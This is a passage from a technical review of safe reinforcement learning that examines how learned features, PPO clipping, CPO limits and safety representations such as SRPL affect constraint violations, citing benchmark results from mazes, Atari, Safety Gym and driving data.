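World models often learn their features by predicting their own next features, and an encoder can do this well while dropping information that matters for control. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) tries to preserve unstable modes, which are parts of a system's motion that grow unless something corrects them. The method trains another network to reconstruct the agent's actions from the features at the start and end of a sequence, so the encoder has to keep information about the effects of those actions.

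If the features omit an unstable mode, safety can become impossible to verify. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system with one visible and one hidden quantity, in which safety falls as the hidden quantity grows. The hidden quantity stays at zero if it starts there, but grows exponentially if it starts slightly above zero. The features are identical in both cases at every moment, yet one run stays safe and the other becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that uses only the features and actions can detect the danger. This includes a monitor that checks for prediction errors, because the world model predicts the features perfectly.

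The outcome is much better if the hidden quantity shrinks over time. The designer then needs only a finite safety margin, which covers errors in the world model and the largest drop in safety among states with the same features. This drop plays the same role as D in the critic.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested a case in which the danger was clearly visible. A planner pushed a ball through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. The camera images showed the block, while the other inputs were only the ball's position and velocity. The filter checked each action and made the ball brake if it predicted a collision. The researchers compared features from three sources: the planner's own world model, a world model that also learned to predict safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only for safety.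 They set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

The most direct test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other:

| Features | Pairs separated | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
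| World model with safety labels | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The world model's encoder kept almost no information about the block. The features of paired scenes were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. This happened even though training included the action-reconstruction objective, probably because the ball's position and velocity were enough to reconstruct the actions. The resulting filter rejected nearly twice as many safe actions as the filter with the safety encoder, and accepted five times as many of the actions that the block made unsafe.

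Mootz and colleagues also prove that merging forces a filter to be overly cautious. They sort similar features and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If the filter accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions, it must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. With 100 groups of features, at least 94% of safe actions shared a cell with an unsafe one for both world models, compared with about 45% for the safety encoder. The trained filters refused far fewer safe actions because they could also make distinctions within a cell.

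Adding safety labels to the world model barely helped, which is some evidence that a better safety signal won't automatically fix the features. But Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for the safety labels, in one maze, and trained each world model once. The separate encoder also had a different architecture, so its advantage may not come entirely from its training objective.

### Learning the features and the constraint together

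An encoder that has to learn while the agent acts will make mistakes at first, and theorists have begun to bound how much harm these can do. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, study problems whose transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d features of the state and action, and μ(s′) is a list of d numbers for the next state. Two state-action pairs with the same features lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Merging them therefore loses no information about future states, though it can lose a difference in immediate cost.

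The agent doesn't know φ or μ. In each round, it collects a few transitions, fits the features that make all its data most likely, and plans with the resulting model. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint, which Zhou and colleagues state as a minimum "utility" instead of a maximum cost. They assume that the agent chooses from a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one, that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin, and that the agent can solve the fitting and planning problems exactly.

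The data must cover actions that the current policy avoids. For example, an agent that always goes slow in B collects no evidence about going fast there. The reward and safety predictions both depend on the learned features, so an error in the features can make an action look more rewarding or safer than it is, or both. The algorithm therefore mixes random actions into its data collection and adds a bonus to both predictions where it has little data.

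Under these assumptions, the total lost reward and the total constraint violation over K rounds both grow roughly as √K, so the average per round halves when K quadruples. These totals leave out the random actions. When Zhou and colleagues count them, the totals grow as K^(3/4), and halving the average takes 16 times as many rounds. In both results, a safe round can also make up for an unsafe one. With a stricter measure that doesn't allow this, and with random actions counted, the totals grow as K^(7/8), so halving the average takes 256 times as many rounds. None of these results guarantees that any single episode is safe during learning.

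In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prove a K^(3/4) bound for a method that learns features without fitting a full model of the transitions. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of the same features that determine the transitions. They acknowledge that this excludes costs unrelated to the dynamics, such as Safety Gym's painted hazards. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the planner use the true utility of every state and action. Neither theory explains how an encoder can learn a distinction that matters only for cost.

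Liu and colleagues tested a practical version on a task where the agent sees noisy images and must find a sequence of six correct actions while avoiding a hazardous one. This version came close to the maximum reward within the constraint, while CPO and a Lagrangian method earned almost nothing and violated the constraint. The comparison doesn't show that the features made the difference, because the agent gets no reward until it completes the whole sequence, so the other methods may have explored too little. With a sequence of twelve actions, the new method earned a reward of only 0.021 out of 1. The practical version also learns features in a simpler way that the proof doesn't cover.

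In a cleaner comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a Lagrangian agent on Safety Gym with and without learned features, using a neural approximation of their method and three runs of a million steps each. On the three tasks they report, learned features reduced the average final cost from 27.9 to 16.5, from 32.2 to 12.1, and from 13.0 to 10.9. The ranges overlap on every task, and they describe these as their completed positive results, so other tasks may have gone worse. Returns rose from about −1.4 to just below zero, whereas Lagrangian agents in other experiments earned more than 20 on a similar goal task. The lower costs therefore mean little, because the agents had apparently not learned the tasks.

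The improvement, if real, also can't come from removing aliasing, because the agent without learned features used the raw state, which contains everything the features were computed from. At most, the learned features made that information easier to use.

### When the information is there but goes unused

Defenders of the other views can build on this point by arguing that exact aliasing should be rare if the observation is complete and the whole network trains together. A wide network with random initial weights almost never gives two different inputs identical features, and training tends to push features apart when distinguishing two states would benefit the agent. In the example with A and B, the reward in A favours going fast and the cost in B favours going slow, so training should amplify any difference between them that the encoder already responds to. On this argument, an unsafe agent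 usually has the information it needs, and the fault lies in its data, cost signal or penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, even an agent that recognises B perfectly goes fast there.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes world models that make false predictions in situations their training data do not cover, which causes the safety filter to underestimate the danger. A better encoder would not supply the missing information about what happens in those situations.

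The maze experiment gives this argument some support. Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on several inputs, again accepting about 2% of unsafe actions. With only the ball's position and velocity, it rejected 55.6% of safe actions. With the world model's features, it rejected 30.2%, although these contain almost nothing about the block either. With the full state, including the exact position of the block, it still rejected 25.9%, compared with 16.1% for the safety encoder's features. The form of the information therefore made a large difference even when nothing was missing from the input. A supporter of the feature view can accept this result, since it still means that good features help.

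The reply from complete observations is strongest for small numerical inputs, such as the distance and speed of a braking car. It is much weaker when the encoder is frozen or, like the world model in the maze, trained on another objective, because the cost then does not affect the features. Even when the whole network trains together, how strongly training pushes the encoder to separate B from A depends on how often the agent visits B and observes the cost of going fast there. If it rarely does, the lack of data weakens the features, and training may even merge states that the encoder once kept apart.

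## Can a limit on policy change hold when the features are poor?

CPO, PPO and related algorithms limit how far one update can change the policy. Supporters of the update-rule view expect this limit to prevent sudden losses of safety. But if poor features can let an update exceed the limit, a better update rule protects the agent only as long as its encoder keeps producing good features. Most of the evidence comes from PPO agents trained to maximize reward without a cost constraint.

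### What clipping limits

PPO collects a batch of data with the current policy, π_old, and then takes many small gradient steps on that batch. For each recorded state and action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

r = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

It then maximises the average of

min(r × A(s, a), clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A(s, a))

Here, clip replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. Typical values of ε are 0.1 and 0.2.

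If the advantage is positive, this expression grows with r up to 1 + ε and is flat beyond that, so the sample stops pushing the probability up. If the advantage is negative, the sample stops pushing the probability down once r falls below 1 − ε. Clipping never stops a sample from reversing a change in the wrong direction. For example, if an action with a negative advantage has become more likely, its sample keeps pushing the probability down, however far r has risen.

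A sample that has reached its limit stops contributing, but its ratio can still move further because all states share the network's weights, which other samples continue to update. Clipping therefore relies on the assumption, stated by Moalla and colleagues, that updates computed on different states are roughly at right angles to each other, so a change for one state barely affects the rest. PPO-Lagrangian relies on the same assumption because it changes only the advantage in this formula. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that PPO "does not make the policy update mathematically safe", and lists wrong advantages and too many passes over old data among the causes of failure.

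How well the assumption holds depends on the features. When a gradient step on state x changes the weights of the policy head, the action scores in state y change in proportion to the inner product φ(x) · φ(y). The scores in y stay the same if the two feature vectors are at right angles. If the vectors point in the same direction, the scores in y move with those in x, and move further if φ(y) is longer than φ(x).

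### Two states and one feature

Moalla and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which only one feature is still active. With two actions, the policy is then

π(a₁|s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w × φ(s)))

where w is the difference between the two actions' weights. Suppose φ(x) = 1, φ(y) = 3 and w starts at 0, so a₁ has a probability of 0.5 in both states. Its advantage is positive in both, and ε is 0.2, so the probability should stop at 0.6 in each.

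State y reaches a probability of 0.6 first, when w is 0.135 and the probability in x is only 0.53. Samples from y then stop contributing, but those from x keep raising w until x also reaches 0.6, at w = 0.405. By then the probability in y is about 0.77, a ratio of 1.54 when the limit is 1.2. The other action's probability in y has fallen from 0.5 to 0.23, below the clip range's minimum of 0.4. The next batch starts from the new policy, so the limits reset. If x then moves to its new limit of 0.72, y moves to 0.94.

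The risk depends on which states are in the batch and how accurate the cost critic is. Suppose a₁ means going fast, which is harmless in x but dangerous in y. If the batch includes y and the critic predicts a high cost there, the updates from y oppose those from x. If y is too rare to appear in the batch, or the critic predicts a low cost there, nothing opposes the updates from x, and the agent becomes much more likely to go fast in y because going fast worked in x.

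### Collapse on games and simulated robots

Moalla and colleagues tested whether ordinary PPO agents ever develop features this poor. They trained agents on six Atari games, using screen images as input, and on four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Hopper). They tried two activation functions on each robot, for a total of eight robot settings. The policy and the critic had separate networks, and they trained each configuration five times.

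They also varied the number of epochs, or passes over each batch, from 4 to 8 on Atari and from 10 to 20 on the robots. An agent's data change as its policy changes, and extra epochs fit the network more closely to each temporary batch. If changing data damage the features, the damage should appear sooner with more epochs.

The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot settings. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots. Extra epochs made the collapse happen sooner, but on the game Phoenix, agents with the standard four epochs also collapsed when training ran for 200 million steps instead of 100 million. The critic's rank was still high when the policy failed on Phoenix, so a failing critic doesn't explain the collapse there.

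The collapsed agents did not recover. They had lost the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. To measure it, Moalla and colleagues saved copies of the network during training and trained each copy for the same limited time to imitate a randomly initialised network. Later copies did worse, and the policy network's error rose sharply around the time its rank collapsed. An agent in this condition couldn't learn caution from a better penalty or cost signal.

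### Probability ratios near the collapse

Near the collapse, the ratios went far outside the clip range. On Phoenix, the average of the ratios below the lower limit fell much further when the policy had few active units or a very low rank. On the robots, some averages approached zero or infinity, so the researchers limited them to between 10⁻¹² and 10¹² for plotting.

When the features were rich, however, the ratios showed no significant correlation with feature quality. On Atari, the trouble began at roughly single-digit ranks. Moalla and colleagues therefore claim a causal link mainly for the period around the collapse. They argue that poor features then weaken the limit on policy change, and the resulting large updates damage the features further. A defender of the update-rule view can fairly reply that the experiment gives little reason to distrust clipping in an agent with rich features.

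Tightening the limit, the obvious remedy within that view, did not work reliably. When Moalla and colleagues varied ε, the speed of the collapse did not change in a consistent direction. The one-feature case suggests a possible reason. With a smaller ε, the samples from x stop earlier, but until then they still move y three times as fast, measured by the action scores.

### Limiting the change in features

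Moalla and colleagues then extended the limit to the features themselves. Their method, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

c × average of ‖z(s) − z_old(s)‖²

Here z(s) is the input to the last hidden layer's activation function, z_old(s) is its value before the update, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to the input because a dead unit outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so a penalty on its output couldn't revive it.

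On Phoenix and another game, NameThisGame, PFO raised the policy's rank, reduced the number of dead units, and brought the ratios much closer to the clip range. None of the 15 runs per game with PFO collapsed, while some runs without it did. Moalla and colleagues chose c only to the nearest power of ten, so careful tuning doesn't explain the result. They also changed Adam, the standard optimiser, in two ways that made it discard old gradients sooner. These changes improved the features on Atari but didn't always prevent collapse.

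PFO's success is good evidence that controlling the features helps, but it doesn't show exactly why. The action probabilities depend on the features, so a penalty on feature change also directly slows changes to the policy. The ratios might have stayed closer to the clip range for that reason alone, even if the features' rank had not increased.

PFO could also have a drawback for safety. If the old encoder represents a dangerous state and a harmless one with the same features, training has to change the features to separate them, and PFO penalises that change. PFO may therefore preserve this kind of error as well as useful distinctions. Moalla and colleagues had no reason to test this, since their agents had no safety constraint.

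### Sharing an encoder with a critic

The policy can also share its encoder with the critic, so that both train the same features. This helped on Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent. The rank of the policy's features settled at a low but workable level, and returns improved in some cases. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the shared features collapsed and so did the agent's performance.

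Gravitar differs from Phoenix in many ways, so Moalla and colleagues also tested sparse rewards on Phoenix itself, hiding each reward with a probability of 90%. Sharing the encoder, which had helped with the full rewards, now hurt. Apparently, when the critic has little to predict, training it does little to make the encoder distinguish between states.

Rare costs could do the same, though this is an inference rather than a finding. The cost critic of an agent that almost never crashes has to predict zero nearly everywhere, and it can do that with very poor features. If the critic shared an encoder with the policy, avoiding crashes might slowly erase the features that let the agent avoid them. The separate networks that Ray and colleagues used on Safety Gym would prevent this particular failure. A reward critic on the same encoder might also prevent it if rewards are frequent.

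### Rival explanations and the limits of rank

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that researchers still disagree about what causes loss of plasticity, and that many proposed causes have counterexamples. They study PPO policies that draw a continuous action, such as a motor torque, from a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ often shrinks during training. They prove, under mild conditions, that as σ shrinks, the expected gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ. Under further assumptions, the sharpness of the loss (how quickly its slope changes) grows at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, these lower bounds rise by factors of 10 and 100.

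A small σ can also push ratios outside the clip range without aliasing. If an update shifts the average action by 0.05, the ratio for the old average action is 0.995 when σ = 0.5 but 0.61 when σ = 0.05. If this explains the collapse, part of the remedy is to change the update rule, and Grieco and colleagues suggest scaling the learning rate with σ². Their account can't explain the Atari results, though, because those agents choose from a fixed list of actions. In Moalla and colleagues' robot experiments, σ was computed from the features, so both mechanisms may have contributed.

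Two papers report that units also die during PPO training on tasks other than games and simulated walking. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dormant units built up in the policy and value networks of an agent that adapted video streaming to changing bandwidth, and that most of them never recovered. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a growing share of dormant units in a drone controller trained with standard PPO, and attributes the controller's lower rewards to them.

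Feature rank is an unreliable warning sign. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) raised the number of epochs for simulated walking robots from five to ten. Rank rose, by about 25% for one type of network, but the gait did not improve. Moalla and colleagues saw rank fall instead. The two groups measured rank differently, and Tommaselli and colleagues made their comparison after only 1,000 iterations, so they may have caught an earlier stage of training.

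They also found that an overall rank can hide an important difference between networks. They measured how many independent directions in the observation affect a robot's actions, and the averages for two types of network were almost the same, 9.77 and 9.85. But one type used 1.36 more directions when most of the robot's feet were in the air than when most were on the ground, while the other used only 0.11 more. A safety researcher could similarly compare states near a hazard with states far from one, which would be more informative about a constrained agent than its overall rank.

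### When two states look alike under the old policy

A policy update can go wrong long before the features collapse. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a "confounding policy update", in which features that suit the old policy are inadequate for the new one.

In their example, the agent usually reaches a common state, but with a small probability p it reaches a rare one. The encoder merges the two. The old policy almost always takes action a₁, which is worth about the same in both states, so the merger does no harm. Action a₂ earns +2 in the common state and −2/p in the rare one. An agent that can't tell the states apart and always takes a₂ earns on average

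(1 − p) × 2 − p × (2/p) = −2p

With p = 0.1, a₂ earns 2 nine times out of ten and loses 20 the tenth time, for an average of −0.2.

Suppose the old policy tries a₂ in 1% of episodes. In 100 episodes it tries a₂ about once, and that attempt has a 90% chance of happening in the common state. If it does, the agent will estimate that a₂ is worth 2, so it may switch to a₂ in both states and end up worse off. If the features separated the two states, the agent could switch in the common state and keep its old behaviour in the rare one.

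The same thing could happen to a constrained agent if the loss of 20 were a cost instead of a negative reward.

### A limit that covers every state

Delgrange and colleagues propose a stricter limit on the policy update. For some constant C between 1 and 2, every action in every state must satisfy

2 − C ≤ π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ≤ C

Clipping with ε = C − 1 is meant to keep to the same range, but this limit is a hard constraint and also covers states missing from the batch. In the one-feature case with C = 1.2, the update would have to stop as soon as y reached 0.6, when x was only 0.53.

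Their Theorem 1 shows that if an agent repeatedly moves to the policy with the highest expected advantage within this limit, its value never falls and it converges to the best possible policy. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, exact advantages, and data from every state. It also assumes the agent can choose among all policies, so it doesn't cover an encoder that merges states.

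The other three theorems bring in the encoder, together with a world model that predicts rewards and the next features. Theorem 2 bounds the difference between a new policy's real return and its return in the world model by

T × (L_R/γ + K × L_P) / (1/D − γ)

Here T is the average episode length, L_R and L_P are the average errors in predicting rewards and features on the old policy's data, K measures how sharply value can change with the features, and D is the largest probability ratio. By Theorem 3, if the encoder stays fixed during an update, the real improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus a similar error term.

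These results require D to be below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 when γ = 0.99. PPO's usual clip range allows ratios of 1.1 or 1.2, which are above this limit. Even when D is below the limit, the bound can be very loose. With D = 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps, perfect feature predictions and an average reward error of only 0.001, it allows a difference of about 200, which is the most that any two returns can differ if each reward is between −1 and 1.

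Theorem 4 is the most relevant to aliasing. For the new policy's values, it shows that

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ K × distance between φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) + a tolerance

If the prediction errors are small, two states with the same features must have similar values. But this holds only with high probability over the states that the old policy visits, so a state that the agent almost never reaches can be an exception. For a careful agent, these rare states include the dangerous ones. Even states with similar values can need different actions.

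Small steps help because they give the agent more time to learn to distinguish the common and rare states before it takes a₂ often. The values of these states differ by only 0.01 × 22 = 0.22 when the policy takes a₂ 1% of the time, but by 2.2 when it takes a₂ 10% of the time. With a ratio limit of 1.01, getting from 1% to 10% takes at least 230 updates, each with fresh data, compared with 13 at a limit of 1.2. The extra updates produce more losses of 20 that the world model fails to predict, and these errors train the encoder to separate the states.

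### DeepSPI in a maze and on Atari

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, is a version of PPO that also trains a world model. Earlier methods such as DeepMDP add the world model's prediction errors to the loss as a separate term. This can change the policy by more than the limit allows, because any change to the encoder also changes the policy. DeepSPI instead subtracts the prediction errors from the advantage, inside the clipped objective, so that clipping also restrains changes to the encoder.

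Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that strictly enforcing the ratio limit is much harder in practice. Clipping only removes the incentive to exceed the limit on sampled states, and experiments by Moalla and colleagues show that clipping can fail when features are poor. DeepSPI therefore depends on its world model to keep the features good enough for clipping to work.

A small maze, shown to the agents as raw pixels, tested the confounding update directly. The agent enters an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one 20% of the time. At the end of either corridor, it can move right for a reward of 1. Moving up earns about 5.3 in the upper corridor and loses about 47 in the lower one. PPO's encoder merged the two end cells, and the agent always moved right, for a discounted return of about 4.8. DeepSPI separated the cells and earned about 8, close to the best possible. Each result is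 the median of ten runs.

PPO's agent learned the cautious policy of always moving right, which avoided the large loss and was the best it could do with merged features. The experiment shows that the choice of training method can determine whether an encoder separates two such states, but it doesn't show which part of DeepSPI was responsible. DeepSPI had both a world model and a much narrower clip range, about 0.01, while PPO ran with its default settings. Running PPO with the narrower range would help separate the two effects.

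On the standard set of 57 Atari games, with extra randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and DeepMDP. It also predicted the next features more accurately than DeepMDP, but not the rewards. A run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO. Delgrange and colleagues kept PPO's default settings for these games, except for data collection. The usual clip range on Atari is 0.1, which is ten times what the theorems allow, so the scores are better evidence for the method than for the guarantee.

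In this work, a "safe" policy improvement is one that doesn't make the return substantially worse, which is a narrower meaning than "safe" has in constrained reinforcement learning. An agent could meet that requirement while crashing more often if it earned enough extra reward. Neither Delgrange and colleagues nor Moalla and colleagues imposed a constraint on cost.

### What would carry over to CPO

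CPO's limit on the average KL divergence should work better than clipping when features overlap. CPO checks the effect of the whole update on all the sampled states, so an overshoot in y counts towards the limit even if the samples from x caused it. If x and y are equally common in the one-feature case, a limit of 0.01 stops the update when the probability of a₁ is about 0.53 in x and 0.59 in y.

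The protection weakens when y is rare. If y makes up 1% of the data, the same limit allows about 0.57 in x and 0.69 in y. If y is missing from the batch, CPO doesn't measure the change there. So poor features can cause large policy changes in rare states under CPO too, although neither study tested this.

A ratio limit in every state would close this gap in theory and tighten CPO's bound on a new policy's cost. That bound depends on the largest average cost advantage in any state. With C = 1.01, this average can be at most 1% of the average size of the old policy's cost advantages in the same state. But nobody can check the ratio in states the agent hasn't visited, and such small steps would make learning very slow.

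Theorem 4 could carry over as well if the world model also predicted cost. If its prediction errors were small, the representation then couldn't merge many states with very different future costs. As it stands, the theorem doesn't cover differences in cost, and neither does ordinary bisimulation.

The closest experiment with explicit constraints is in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026). In one benchmark, a robot arm learns a series of household tasks and incurs a cost for tipping over a coffee mug. The task changes every 2 million steps, but the safety rule stays the same. CPO's violations spiked when the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, and again when the button task came back. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

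Another method, Safe EWC, showed no such spike. It subtracts the cost from the reward and penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks, so it restrains the whole network and not only the action probabilities. This fits the idea that a limit on policy change is not enough by itself. However, Safe EWC completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so it may have avoided the spike because the arm did too little to knock over a mug.

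Forgotten features could have caused CPO's spikes, but the policy head could also have changed while the encoder kept the relevant information. A third possibility is that the new task took the arm into unfamiliar positions, where even good features may not help at first. Coursey and colleagues compared rewards, costs and forgetting, which aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

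## Do features trained for safety help when the update rule stays the same?

A fair test of the feature view changes only the features of an existing constrained algorithm and keeps its update rule, cost signal and budget. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this. Its method, SRPL, adds a learned prediction of danger to the agent's features and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

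### When every state looks dangerous

Their first experiment uses Island Navigation, a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Entering the water brings a large penalty and ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The agent sees an image of the whole grid. The researchers chose the layout for each episode at random from four islands, which made it harder to memorise a route.

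One agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After early falls into the water, its estimates became equally low whether the nearest water was one cell away or three. The agent then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ran out of time. A second agent also received the distance to the nearest water. It gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells further away, explored more of the island, and learned the best route.

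The timid DQN resembles the agent from the two-state example that could not tell A from B and went slow everywhere under a high penalty. But the DQN's uniform estimates don't prove that its encoder merged the states, because an agent that stops exploring also stops collecting the experience that would correct its estimates. Mani and colleagues blame primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on later learning. They tried a known remedy, resetting the network during training, but it caused many more failures and little improvement.

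CPO can learn policies that are just as overcautious. In a task where a simulated hand has to turn a pen without dropping it, a tighter cost limit led to fewer drops but also less progress. At a limit of 0.01, the hand learned not to move at all.

### The steps-to-cost model

Agents rarely receive an exact distance to danger, so SRPL learns a substitute. After each episode it labels every state with δ, the number of steps until the next violation. If no violation follows, δ is set to a fixed horizon. A separate network, the steps-to-cost model, takes a state and predicts a probability for each possible label. Its loss for one state is

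L = −log p(δ | s)

which is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. In the Safety Gym tasks the horizon is 80 steps, divided into bins of 4, so the model outputs 20 numbers.

Suppose half of the recorded visits to a state led to a violation ten steps later and the other half led to none. The best prediction puts half the probability on the bin containing 10 and half on the last bin. If the violations had come on the next step instead, the probability of failure would still be 0.5, but the first half would go on the bin containing 1, and the agent would have less time to react.

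The agent receives these numbers alongside its ordinary features:

input = [φ(s), p(· | s)]

φ(s) is the encoder's output for images and the raw readings for lidar and joint sensors. If an image encoder gives a dangerous state and a harmless one the same features, the policy can still treat them differently as long as the steps-to-cost model separates them.

SRPL's model learns from a store of recent experience that includes data from older policies. CPO alone discards those data after each update, so adding SRPL changes which data are used in training as well as the features.

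### CPO with and without SRPL

Mani and colleagues trained both versions five times on the pen task, a driving simulator and two Safety Gym tasks:

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with SRPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 |
| Pen: failures during training | 6,667 ± 363 | 4,797 ± 931 |
| Driving: success rate | 0.088 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.34 |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 ± 366 | 1,997 ± 151 |
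| Goal: return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 11.63 ± 2.28 |
| Goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Button: return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | 2.21 ± 1.16 |
| Button: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.53 ± 0.05 |

SRPL improved every average. The spreads are wide, especially for driving, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. On the goal task, the return nearly doubled, while the cost rate fell by only 7%. The cost rates without and with SRPL amount to about 16 and 15 per 1,000-step episode. Both are above the limit of 10, but they include early training, when agents act least safely.

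The same pattern was clearer with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier. On the goal task, SRPL raised the return from 2.96 to 7.31, while the cost per 100 steps barely changed, from 1.09 to 1.07.

Changing the algorithm can matter as much as adding SRPL. *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a reward of 4.2 for CPO and 13.4 for PPO-Lagrangian, both without special features, on Safety-Gymnasium's version of the goal task, also with a limit of 10. The two papers used different inputs and training set-ups, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, SRPL's gain over CPO doesn't show that features were the main thing limiting CPO's performance.

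### What the agent needs to know about danger

Mani and colleagues also tried adding a single probability of failure under the current policy as the prediction, but it gave no improvement. They explain that CPO's cost critic already captures this information. The explanation is incomplete, because the critic only influences training, and the policy does not receive its output when choosing an action. If the policy had simply been unable to tell dangerous states from harmless ones, even a single number should have helped. The result suggests that the agent lacked something more specific, such as how soon the danger would arrive.

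Predicting the full distribution of the number of steps until a violation helped even when the model trained only on the current policy's data. Adding data from older policies helped more. The researchers attribute the further improvement to wider coverage of states and to a prediction that doesn't shift with every policy update.

They then trained the steps-to-cost model on the button task, froze it, and gave it to a new agent learning the goal task. This agent learned faster than plain CPO and met its constraint sooner. A model trained from scratch on the goal task eventually did better, because the two tasks have different hazard layouts. With fine-tuning, the transferred model reached about the same final performance as the one trained from scratch, and the agent satisfied the constraint earlier.

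Mani and colleagues acknowledge that the model misses dangers with a long lead time. For example, if an agent enters a long, one-way track that ends in an unsafe state, the model rates the agent's current state as low-risk because the violation is many steps away. They consider such cases unusual for robots. The model also ignores the severity of a violation, so it can't tell a scrape from a serious crash.

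### Lidar, depth and camera images

If poor features cause unsafe behaviour, the problem should be worse when the encoder has more work to do. Mani and colleagues tested this by training agents on the goal task with three kinds of sensor:

| Sensor | Return: CPO | Return: with SRPL | Cost per 100 steps: CPO | Cost per 100 steps: with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 ± 2.91 | 11.63 ± 2.28 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
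| Depth | 3.78 ± 2.41 | 9.44 ± 3.86 | 1.91 ± 0.48 | 1.66 ± 0.10 |
| Colour camera | 2.54 ± 1.84 | 8.13 ± 4.46 | 2.00 ± 0.33 | 1.70 ± 0.37 |

(The paper also prints percentage reductions in cost of about 20%, 27% and 30%, but the averages in the table imply 7%, 13% and 15%.)

CPO did worse on both measures as the input became more complex, which fits the feature view. The difficulty of extracting information from pixels is the natural explanation, since the task, update rule and budget stayed the same.

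The evidence that SRPL helps more with images is weaker. Its percentage gain in return grows from 78% to 220%, but mainly because CPO's return shrinks. The absolute gain is 5.2 with lidar, 5.7 with depth and 5.6 with the camera. The reduction in cost does grow, from 0.12 to 0.30, but the spreads for the camera agents are larger than that difference. SRPL also left a gap between sensors, perhaps because the steps-to-cost model takes the same difficult images as input.

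### A test on recorded traffic

An independent study found a less consistent benefit. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, added SRPL to five constrained algorithms and trained them on traffic scenes from two collections of real driving data, Waymo and NuPlan. A simulator replayed the scenes with other vehicles that could react to the agent. Each cell gives the result without SRPL, then with it:

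| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | NuPlan: cost | NuPlan: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 3.26 → 1.33 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 1.57 → 1.15 | 0.72 → 0.66 |
| TRPO with PID multiplier | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 2.49 → 5.17 | 0.52 → 0.71 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.82 → 0.83 | 1.56 → 3.52 | 0.92 → 0.74 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 3.24 → 2.75 | 0.78 → 0.85 |

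SRPL improved both cost and success in four of the ten comparisons. It made both worse in one, OnCRPO on NuPlan. With CPO, which had benefited greatly from SRPL in the original experiments, SRPL lowered the cost but did not raise the success rate on either data set.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that the benefit depends on the algorithm and the data. They report that SRPL made agents more robust to sensor noise and better at driving in the data set they had not trained on. The results are averages over 1,000 test scenes, and the reported spreads measure variation between scenes, so they don't show how much the results would change if the same agent were trained again.

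### Training the encoder to predict feasibility

SRPL adds a prediction alongside the features. FCSRL, an earlier method by Cen and colleagues, instead trains an encoder to produce features that make danger easy to predict.

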